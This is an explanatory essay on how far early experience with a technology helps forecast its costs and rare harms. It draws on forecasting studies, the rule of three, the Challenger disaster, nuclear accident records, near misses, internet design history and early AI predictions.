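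The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributed this difference to the fact that computing and communications equipment had already been getting better and cheaper for some time by 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend.

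Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, although he considers other readings of their statement. He also notes that nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same list, which makes it hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were. Kahn and Wiener had not built most of these technologies, so the grades their forecasts received are better evidence about which fields are predictable than about the value of early experience.

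Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar difference between fields. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (entirely false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use. The average score was 0.76.

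| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

Forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87 and those about physical technologies 0.65, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti do not claim to know the reason, but Albright's explanation would also fit these results. The overall score is probably too high, because Kott and Perconti left out forecasts too vague to grade. They also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made hits and misses easier to count but changed what the forecasters had said.

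Kott and Perconti's score is also much higher than one from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which they cite. In that study, only 14 per cent of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were successful, compared with 38 to 39 per cent of shorter-range ones. Much of the gap between the two studies may come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length. If a technology was predicted to arrive in 30 years and arrived in 15, the forecast would fail their test but pass Kott and Perconti's. Forecasters may well be better at predicting what will become possible than at predicting when it will happen.

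Kott and Perconti did not count important technologies that nobody predicted, which they regard as a serious limitation. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked for such omissions from the "breakthrough technologies" chosen by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four of the magazine's choices had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that it had not chosen also exceeded that amount, three of them with sales above $100 billion. Sales do not measure technical success, since a device can work perfectly and find few buyers. Funk thinks the magazine focused too much on scientific discoveries as the source of new technologies.

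### Experts compared with trend lines

If specialists have useful knowledge that prices leave out, their cost forecasts should be more accurate than simple extrapolation. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected forecasts for six energy technologies from expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible future values and how likely each is. The specialists had made these forecasts over the previous decade or so. Meng and colleagues compared them with forecasts from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws that used only data from before each forecast date, and checked both against actual costs in 2019.

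The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the specialists' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods' middle estimates were too high for five of the six. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the specialists' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews had also often found specialists' forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

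Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in most cases. Their comparison covered only six technologies over at most ten years. All six were in energy, where the same policies and market forces can lower many costs at once. Another reason for caution is that the specialists made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, while the researchers ran the models afterwards. Even if a model uses only old data, the people choosing it know which technologies succeeded and which kinds of model have worked. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, criticise other forecasters for selecting data in biased ways and for overfitting, or tailoring a model so closely to past data that it predicts new data badly.

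Models can be inaccurate too. Most large models of energy and the economy have overestimated the cost of renewable power, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 such models. For solar, 85 per cent of the scenarios had higher costs than their middle forecast. Most of the disagreement disappeared when they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting prices. A pioneer could make the same mistake by relying on what a component cost ten years ago.

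CMCC, a climate research centre where one of the researchers worked, says in its summary of the research that specialists can use information that is not yet widely available or that nobody has written down. They may also be the only source when a technology is so new that no one has collected cost data, and early builders are the obvious people to ask then. But the comparison by Meng and colleagues could include only technologies with recorded costs, so it doesn't show how well specialists do when they are most needed.

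### Errors in both directions

Specialists have often been too pessimistic about renewable energy. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what respondents to an earlier survey had predicted in 2015. Costs had fallen much faster in those five years than the 2015 respondents had expected. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes another set of forecasts, in which specialists expected battery packs for electric trucks to cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024.

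One possible reason is that people close to a technology see its obstacles more clearly than its opportunities. Trancik and colleagues call this the pessimism hypothesis and say it needs more study. They also suggest that people find it hard to imagine how small improvements add up. A cost that falls by 10 per cent a year will fall by almost 90 per cent over 20 years. Reputation may matter too. Gambhir, who studies energy cost forecasts, told Quartz in 2021 that experts risk getting "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent fall within ten years.

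Specialists can also be too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasting, describes an analysis of large technology surveys in Germany and Austria in the 1990s. People who rated themselves as the most knowledgeable about a topic were more optimistic than people who rated themselves slightly lower. A listener who doesn't know which way a particular pioneer leans has no good way to correct the forecast except by comparing it with the trend.

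### Asking about the design instead of the price

Researchers can also ask specialists about a technology's characteristics instead of its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked specialists to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be customised for the site. Standardised products such as solar panels tend to get cheaper faster than complex ones that engineers have to adapt to each site, so the researchers used the ratings to choose a likely rate of improvement from the records of similar technologies.

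Ana can say reliably whether a battery pack has to be redesigned for every model of bicycle, because she has done the redesigning. The records of other products can then indicate how quickly the costs of such designs usually fall. Sievert and colleagues checked this method against the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected and actual costs overlapped by 83 to 100 per cent. These three technologies already had long cost records, though, so the method has yet to be tested on the harder case of a new technology whose costs nobody knows.

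## What years without disaster say about rare harm

Engineers can measure a technology's cost every year, but a serious accident may happen only once in decades or once in thousands of machines. People who have spent years with a technology often take the absence of accidents as proof that it is safe. In an article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, the public's imagined answer to warnings of a catastrophic cyberattack is "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now".

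This reasoning is sound for common failures. If a machine breaks down once in every ten uses, a hundred quiet uses would be astonishing. If it breaks down once in 10,000 uses, a hundred quiet uses are what almost everyone will experience. (Slow harms, such as lung disease from dust, are a different matter, because workers often notice the signs.)

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a device fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one use is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through *n* uses is (1 − p)^n. If *p* were large, a long clean record would be very unlikely. We can therefore rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

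p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming to have had no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3 per cent. The true rate could still be 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent, a difference that would matter to a patient.

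The upper limit is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, not a best guess. For a best guess, the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession. After *s* failures in *n* trials, it puts the chance that the next trial fails at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 1/(*n* + 2) if nothing has failed yet. Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every chance of failure between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Each trial without a failure makes the higher values less plausible, and after *n* such trials the average of all the values, weighted by plausibility, is 1/(*n* + 2).

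| Trials without failure | 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Laplace's starting assumption gives an untested device a 50 per cent chance of failing, which is far too high for most products. An engineer may have good reasons, from chemistry or from similar products, to start with a much lower figure. But then the low estimate comes mostly from those reasons, which other people can examine, and the engineer's clean record adds little.

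Ana, the battery designer from the earlier example, saw no fires in four years of laboratory testing. If she tested 200 packs, she can rule out a fire rate above 1.5 per cent. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, she would have had a 98 per cent chance of seeing no fires, while a city with 100,000 of her packs would have about ten on average.

Even the 1.5 per cent limit may be too low. If all 200 packs came from one factory and were charged in the same cool room, she can learn little from them about packs from other factories or packs charged in warmer rooms. The calculation also assumes that the device stays the same from trial to trial, but a developing technology usually changes.

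*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule can instead overstate the risk when people combine several limits. If a machine has ten parts and each has passed 300 tests, the upper limit for each part is about 1 per cent, and adding the limits suggests that the machine might fail 10 per cent of the time. But if the parts really had a combined failure rate of 10 per cent, they would almost certainly have failed at least one of the 3,000 tests. The correct upper limit for the whole machine is about 1 per cent.

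### Twenty-four flights before Challenger

The Space Shuttle had completed 24 flights when Challenger broke apart on the 25th, in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Based on those 24 successes alone, the upper limit on the risk of disaster was nearly 12 per cent per flight, but NASA's managers believed the risk was thousands of times lower.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

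The first 24 flights could hardly have settled this disagreement. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 99.98 per cent if the managers were right and 79 per cent if the engineers were, so the record was evidence for the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should then have given the managers a 56 per cent chance of being right. Reaching a factor of 20 would have taken about 300 flights without a loss, and the shuttle flew only 135 times in its 30 years.

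The loss of Challenger was far more informative than the 24 successful flights before it. A loss on any particular flight is 1,000 times more likely if the risk is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000. Together, the 24 successes and the loss favoured the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 by nearly 800 to 1.

NASA did have a larger record. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, said "Statistics don't count for anything", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger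 Disaster* (1989).

It would be too simple to conclude that engineers knew the risk and managers ignored them. Engineers also disagreed with one another, as Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines show:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
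| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The people who built the engines gave a risk estimate less than one-thirtieth of that given by the engineers at Marshall. It is still hard to say whose estimate was closest. No main-engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle, but 135 flights without such a loss only put an upper limit of 2.2 per cent on the risk per flight, which is higher than every estimate in the table.

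NASA later recalculated the risk of the early shuttle flights in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), using a detailed model of the shuttle and knowledge from 30 years of flights. The analysis put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 soon afterwards, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). A press report by collectSPACE gives slightly different figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

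If the risk was 1 in 10, the engineers had also underestimated it, by a factor of about ten. The shuttle would have had only an 8 per cent chance of completing 24 flights safely, so the programme would have been very lucky. But these figures come from a model whose makers knew about both fatal accidents, and may overstate the danger of the early flights.

Hamlin also found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. NASA was gaining experience but had not dealt with the main sources of danger, which became clear only after the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a thorough risk analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk, because it would have missed or underrated the causes of those two accidents. This problem is common with new rockets. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing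 a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that early flights have failed much more often than risk models predicted. The models typically describe a mature rocket, after engineers have found and fixed many of its early faults.

### Testing the Reactor Safety Study

Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown by working at one nuclear plant. An engineer who spends 30 years at a reactor without a meltdown can rule out an annual risk above about 10 per cent, but no one thought the risk was anywhere near that high.

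The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study therefore calculated the risk of a core melt from how likely the reactor's parts were to fail. Analysts listed the sequences of failures that could melt the core, estimated the probability of each and added the results. They arrived at one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

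The method is weakest when a single event can disable several safety systems at once. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives the example of the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them together. Critics had attacked the Reactor Safety Study long before then, and in 1978 the Commission said it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable.

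Researchers have since compared the study's figure with the worldwide record. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years: a 1967 accident in Scotland, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. Benjamin and colleagues left out the Scottish accident, as did Raju, who also included three accidents in France and East Germany in which part of the fuel melted.

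In the table below, the three reactors that melted at Fukushima count as one accident. The last column shows the probability of at least the number of accidents listed if the true rate had been one in 20,000 and accidents were independent.

| Who counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
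| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.7% |
| Raju | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.01% |

By all three counts, reactors worldwide seem to have melted down more often than the study predicted for American ones. How confident we can be in this depends on what we count. Raju prefers to count each Fukushima reactor separately, which raises his total to eight accidents.

Defenders of risk models object to combining reactors in this way. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) argue on behalf of the US regulator that worldwide averages treat all reactors as interchangeable, although they differ in design, operation and exposure to hazards such as floods. Operators also made many changes after Three Mile Island. An average that includes Chernobyl may be a poor guide to the risk at a modern American plant.

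The American record alone is much weaker evidence against the 1975 study. Siu and colleagues count one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. They calculate that the true rate per reactor-year is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,250, a range that includes the study's figure of one in 20,000. At that rate, American reactors would have had about a 17 per cent chance of at least one melt in that time. The record is therefore consistent with the study's estimate but cannot confirm it.

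The objection to pooling is reasonable, but people can use it to dismiss any accident. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that a common response to an accident abroad is "we don't build our reactors that way". *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) describes the extreme version, in which every reactor is unique and each accident supposedly happens at a plant unlike the last. On that view, no record could count against a risk estimate, and an early engineer's trouble-free years could not support one either. Siu and colleagues don't go that far. They accept that analysts should re-examine their models when the results differ greatly from the worldwide record.

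One answer to the objection is to allow for improvement over time. Raju let the accident rate fall by up to a factor of 50 as the industry gained experience, and still found manufacturers' claims for new reactors highly implausible. Westinghouse put the risk of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at about one in two million per year. That is roughly a thousand times lower than the average rate Raju observed, so his cap of 50 nearly ruled the claim out from the start, and someone who believes the new design is a thousand times safer will not accept that cap.

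Less serious events are more common, so they provide more evidence about whether reactors became safer. Using a list of 99 accidents and incidents, Rose and Sweeting estimated that the yearly rate per reactor fell from 0.01 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. This suggests that reactors became safer, but only by a factor of 2.5. However, the list is incomplete, and a shorter list showed no clear improvement.

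Benjamin and colleagues read the Reactor Safety Study more favourably. They argue that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had causes the study left out, such as poor control-room instruments and certain operator mistakes, and that only Fukushima came from a type of risk analysts had already recognised. One accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's prediction, so the analysts may have been roughly right about the dangers they considered. A single accident is very weak evidence for this, but the explanation also fits the shuttle, where the largest errors came from dangers that people had missed or underrated.

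### Why personal experience makes rare events seem rarer

People may also give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. When psychologists tell people the odds of a gamble, people tend to give unlikely outcomes too much weight. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev reported the opposite when people had to discover the odds for themselves.

They gave 100 students choices between two options. Half of the students read a description of each option, such as a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 points. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each click on a button showed one outcome, drawn at random with the same odds, and students could click as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. The two groups chose very differently:

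| Gamble | Safe option | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

In each case, the students who had sampled behaved as if the less likely outcome hardly mattered. They accepted a small chance of a large loss and passed up a small chance of a large win.

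The main reason was that the students took small samples. The typical student clicked about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who clicks seven times on a button with a 10 per cent chance of a large loss has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. The students also gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently. A 2018 review by Dirk Wulff and colleagues, covering more than 6,000 participants, confirmed that small samples were the largest cause of the difference. Some of the difference remained even when people's samples matched the true odds.

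The participants in these experiments clicked for a few minutes for small stakes. An engineer with 20 years of experience has a much larger sample, but the harms in dispute also occur much less than 10 per cent of the time. If 10,000 people each use a machine 100 times and it fails once in 10,000 uses, about 9,900 of them will never see a failure. Nearly all of the other 100 will see one failure in 100 uses, which makes the machine look 100 times more dangerous than it is. Combining all 10,000 people's experience would give an accurate estimate, which almost no one could get from their own experience alone.

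Frightening personal experience, like reassuring experience, is an unreliable guide to how often a rare harm happens. Someone who was present at an early explosion knows that explosions can happen and may know a lot about how they happen, but needs records from everyone else to judge how often they happen.

### Near misses that look like successes

Someone who worked on a technology early may have seen no disasters but several near misses. If people recognise these near misses as warnings, they can learn much more from them than from ordinary successes.

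In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people respond to near misses. In one experiment, participants including NASA staff and students evaluated a manager who had made questionable decisions on an uncrewed space mission. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and both much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

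In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it when a dust storm might damage it. Everyone received the same information about the chance of damage, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. In that group, 75 per cent chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The earlier escapes should not have changed the odds, which participants already knew, but they made the danger feel smaller.

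On several shuttle flights before Challenger's last, hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets. Because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has not collapsed, but its designers did not expect any crack, so they no longer know how much load it can bear. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

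A near miss can also make people more careful if they remember how close it came to disaster. In hurricane studies that Dillon and Tinsley conducted with Matthew Cronin, people took more precautions when a description of an earlier storm emphasised that it had nearly caused serious harm, and fewer when the description emphasised that nothing had happened.

Near misses can also help estimate a risk. If none of Ana's 200 packs caught fire but six overheated, and other tests show that 1 in 50 overheated packs catches fire, she can estimate the fire rate as 6/200 × 1/50, or 6 in 10,000. From the absence of fires alone, she could say only that the rate was probably below 1.5 per cent. The new estimate is still uncertain, because six is a small number and some fires may start in other ways. But it draws on what she saw, which may include incidents nobody else recorded. A listener would therefore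 learn more by asking her how often packs overheated or came close to failing in other ways than by asking whether any caught fire.

### Disasters that leave no survivors

People who saw a technology's early stage can remember a fire or a meltdown, but nobody can remember human extinction, because it would leave no survivors. Anyone who looks back over human history will therefore find that humanity survived, whether the odds of survival were good or terrible.

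In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named the resulting gap in the historical record the "anthropic shadow", and argued that it leads people to underestimate the worst risks. In a simple version of their argument, 100 planets each have a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe, such as a huge asteroid impact, that leaves survivors only 10 per cent of the time. On average, 50 planets escape, and five of the other 50 keep some inhabitants. If the inhabitants of these 55 planets study their past, only those on five planets, or 9 per cent, will find a catastrophe. Anyone who took 9 per cent as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

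The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The inhabitants know that they have survived as well as what their records contain, and survival is more likely where the risk is low. Suppose one theory gives a 50 per cent chance of extinction over some period and another gives 1 per cent. The chance of survival is 50 per cent on the first theory and 99 per cent on the second, so survival favours the safer theory by about two to one. This is the same calculation as for the shuttle's 24 flights. Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that survivors should take their survival for granted, because they could not have observed anything else, and that their survival therefore favours neither theory.

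A story by the philosopher John Leslie supports treating survival as evidence. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, hears them all fire and finds that he is alive. He has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, although he could never have observed his own death. One reply is that with enough prisoners, a few would survive by luck, and only they would be left to wonder about it. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

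Even if survival counts fully as evidence, we can learn little from it about the risks of new technologies. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three limits the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes to about 1 in 67,000. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and 81 years of survival rule out only yearly extinction risks above about 3.6 per cent.

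## When the mature technology differs from the early one

A person who works on a technology in its early years learns about it as it was then. By the time it matures, it may be far larger or have different users or a different design, and some of the early lessons will no longer apply. The internet is a good case for studying the effects of growth and new users, because much of its basic design has survived since the 1970s. Artificial intelligence is a better case for studying the effects of a new design, because researchers have abandoned most of the methods they used in the 1960s.

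### What the internet's designers put first

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's research agency started in 1969 to connect computers at universities and research contractors. David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s, later wrote down what the designers had been trying to achieve. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, started from the basic aim of connecting existing networks and listed seven further goals in order of importance:

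1. Keep communicating when networks, or the gateways between them, fail.
2. Support several types of communication service.
3. Work over many kinds of network.
4. Let different organisations manage their own parts.
5. Be cost-effective.
6. Make it easy to attach a computer.
7. Keep account of who uses the network's resources.

Clark explained that this order suited a military network. In wartime, keeping messages moving matters more than recording who sent them. He thought designers of a commercial network would clearly have put these goals at the opposite end of the list, so he understood in 1988 that the design suited particular users.

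The word "security" does not appear in the list. In about 2008, Clark put security at the top of a new list of requirements for a future internet. When he added a commentary to the paper in 2013, he found the original omission odd and had difficulty reconstructing what the designers had been thinking. Since Clark had trouble recovering his own reasoning after 25 years, listeners should generally trust documents from the early years more than a pioneer's memories of them.

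### A larger network

The network's designers kept the record of each conversation in the two computers taking part, rather than in the gateways between them, so that the conversation could continue by another route if a gateway failed. The drawback was that the network depended on every attached computer behaving properly.

Clark acknowledged in 1988 that bad software on one computer could harm the whole network. The designers had tolerated this risk because the first experiments used only a few versions of the software, which they could control. As the network grew, the problem occasionally became serious. In 2013 Clark wrote that the designers had anticipated it but had no idea how to think about it. Recognizing the danger early did not tell them how to manage it in a larger network.

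In the mid-1970s, some engineers proposed variable-length internet addresses, which could have grown as more computers joined. The internet's designers rejected the idea because the routers of the day would have struggled to read such addresses fast enough. They chose a fixed length that allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the central pool of unused ones ran out in 2011. Clark thinks leaving "longevity" off his 1988 list of design goals was probably a significant oversight.

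An early participant may still know why a limit exists after the technology has outgrown it. Someone who remembers the slow routers of the 1970s can explain that the address length was a compromise with that hardware, so later engineers know they can safely change it. But that person has no special knowledge of what happens when billions of devices share a network, because nobody had seen that then.

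### Users who could no longer trust one another

In Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), ARPANET engineer Alex McKenzie recalls that the builders might have thought about people trying to break things, but that they were mostly working with friendly people who weren't trying to.

Growth would have undermined that trust even if new users had been as well behaved as the old ones. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, an engineer could spend years on a network of 100 people without meeting one, but a network of a billion has about 100,000.

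Some early participants did notice the danger. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973), a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, warned other ARPANET users that many people had passwords that were easy to guess, such as their first names or the name of their computer spelled backwards. He reported that in the previous few weeks people had deliberately crashed at least two major computers, and that two Los Angeles high school students had obtained the most powerful password on a third.

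Fifteen years later, guessable passwords helped the first famous attack on the internet spread. On 2 November 1988, about three months after Clark's paper appeared, a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It exploited flaws in common software, spread between computers that accepted logins from one another without a password, and guessed passwords by trying people's names and account names, forwards and backwards. Morris had designed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it kept running even if it found one. Copies piled up until computers slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected, though nobody made a reliable count.

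Morris belonged to the research community that the designers had trusted, so it was unsafe to assume that users were friendly even before the general public arrived. Its arrival did make matters worse. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, told eWeek that even a small share of bad users was enough to cause a lot of trouble. The attackers' motives also changed. Clark (2008), in *What Would a More Secure Future Look Like?*, described the earliest attacks as almost playful and those of 2008 as organised crime and cyber-warfare.

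Some network designers in the 1970s did plan for hostile users. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that the Defense Department began designing an encrypted network for military and intelligence use in 1973 and had it working by 1976. The work was classified, and its timing kept it from influencing the civilian internet. Peter Kirstein, who ran the British link to the ARPANET, also put a password on his gateway in 1973. *The First Password on the Internet* (Schneier, 2025) quotes him as reporting no security breach over that link in 15 years.

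These people all had early exposure to computer networks, but they expected different users. A listener should therefore ask which users a pioneer had in mind when forming an opinion about safety. A pioneer who pictured only friendly users can still point out where the design relies on trust, which is a good place to look for weaknesses, but predicting what criminals will do there takes knowledge of criminals. Clark told SC Magazine that the founders had underestimated how much security would depend on the design of applications, such as email programs, because they had no control over what application designers would do.

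### An insider forecast and an outsider's critique

When engineers replace a technology's design, they may also remove the causes of its early failures. Suppose bicycle makers switch to a new kind of battery cell. Ana, the battery designer in the earlier examples, still knows how much power a rider needs to climb a hill, but what she knows about overheating cells may no longer apply. Early AI went through this kind of change, which is unusually well documented because insiders and a prominent critic both published their expectations.

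In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College, introducing the term "artificial intelligence". Ten people would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. The organisers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. They based the project on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

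Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what people knew in 1955, and concluded that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. Rochester had designed a mass-produced computer, Shannon had founded information theory, and the organisers had direct feedback about what computers could do. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do before, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding ordinary English would be much harder. It turned out to be far harder, and the organisers' successes in mathematics had misled them about language.

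Armstrong and colleagues posted an earlier version of this analysis, *AI prediction case study 1*, on a forum, and a reader objected that the proposal was more like a project estimate than an ordinary forecast. On that view, we should compare it with other ambitious research projects, whose planners often tailor estimates to the budget and deadline. The objection is reasonable, because people asking for money for a summer's work have reasons to sound hopeful that are unrelated to their technical judgement.

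Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him as a consultant through his brother, who worked with computers there. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that AI research had repeatedly achieved an early success, made grand claims and then run into unexpected difficulty.

Dreyfus had good evidence. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program Simon had written with two colleagues. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, with poor results. Dreyfus quoted a translation researcher, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who thought the early work had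 solved many problems but only the simplest ones.

Dreyfus also offered an explanation. He thought that people process information in ways that digital computers cannot:

- A chess player has a vague awareness of the whole board, which draws attention to a promising area without a move-by-move search.
- A person solving a problem can tell its essential features from incidental ones without trying every possibility.
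- A listener can use context to understand an ambiguous sentence without first listing all its possible meanings.

Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, while the supposedly better-qualified Dartmouth organisers were badly wrong. They also thought people in 1965 would have had good reason to doubt him, since most confident predictions by outsiders fail. But Dreyfus was an unusual outsider. He had read the researchers' papers closely enough to discuss their programs in detail, which gave him some of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. We can't tell from two documents whether outsiders usually do better. That would take a larger collection of forecasts, such as the database of AI timelines that Armstrong and colleagues also examined.

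### How Dreyfus's claims have aged

Armstrong and colleagues wrote before modern language models, which learn to use language from enormous amounts of text. In 2014 they could still write that nobody had completed any of the Dartmouth tasks. Dreyfus's claims look less impressive now:

| Dreyfus's claim | With the methods of 1965 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Programs cannot cope with ambiguous language | Held: translation programs worked badly | Overturned: language models translate and converse fluently |
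| Chess needs a human kind of attention | Seemed to hold: programs played badly | Overturned in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion |
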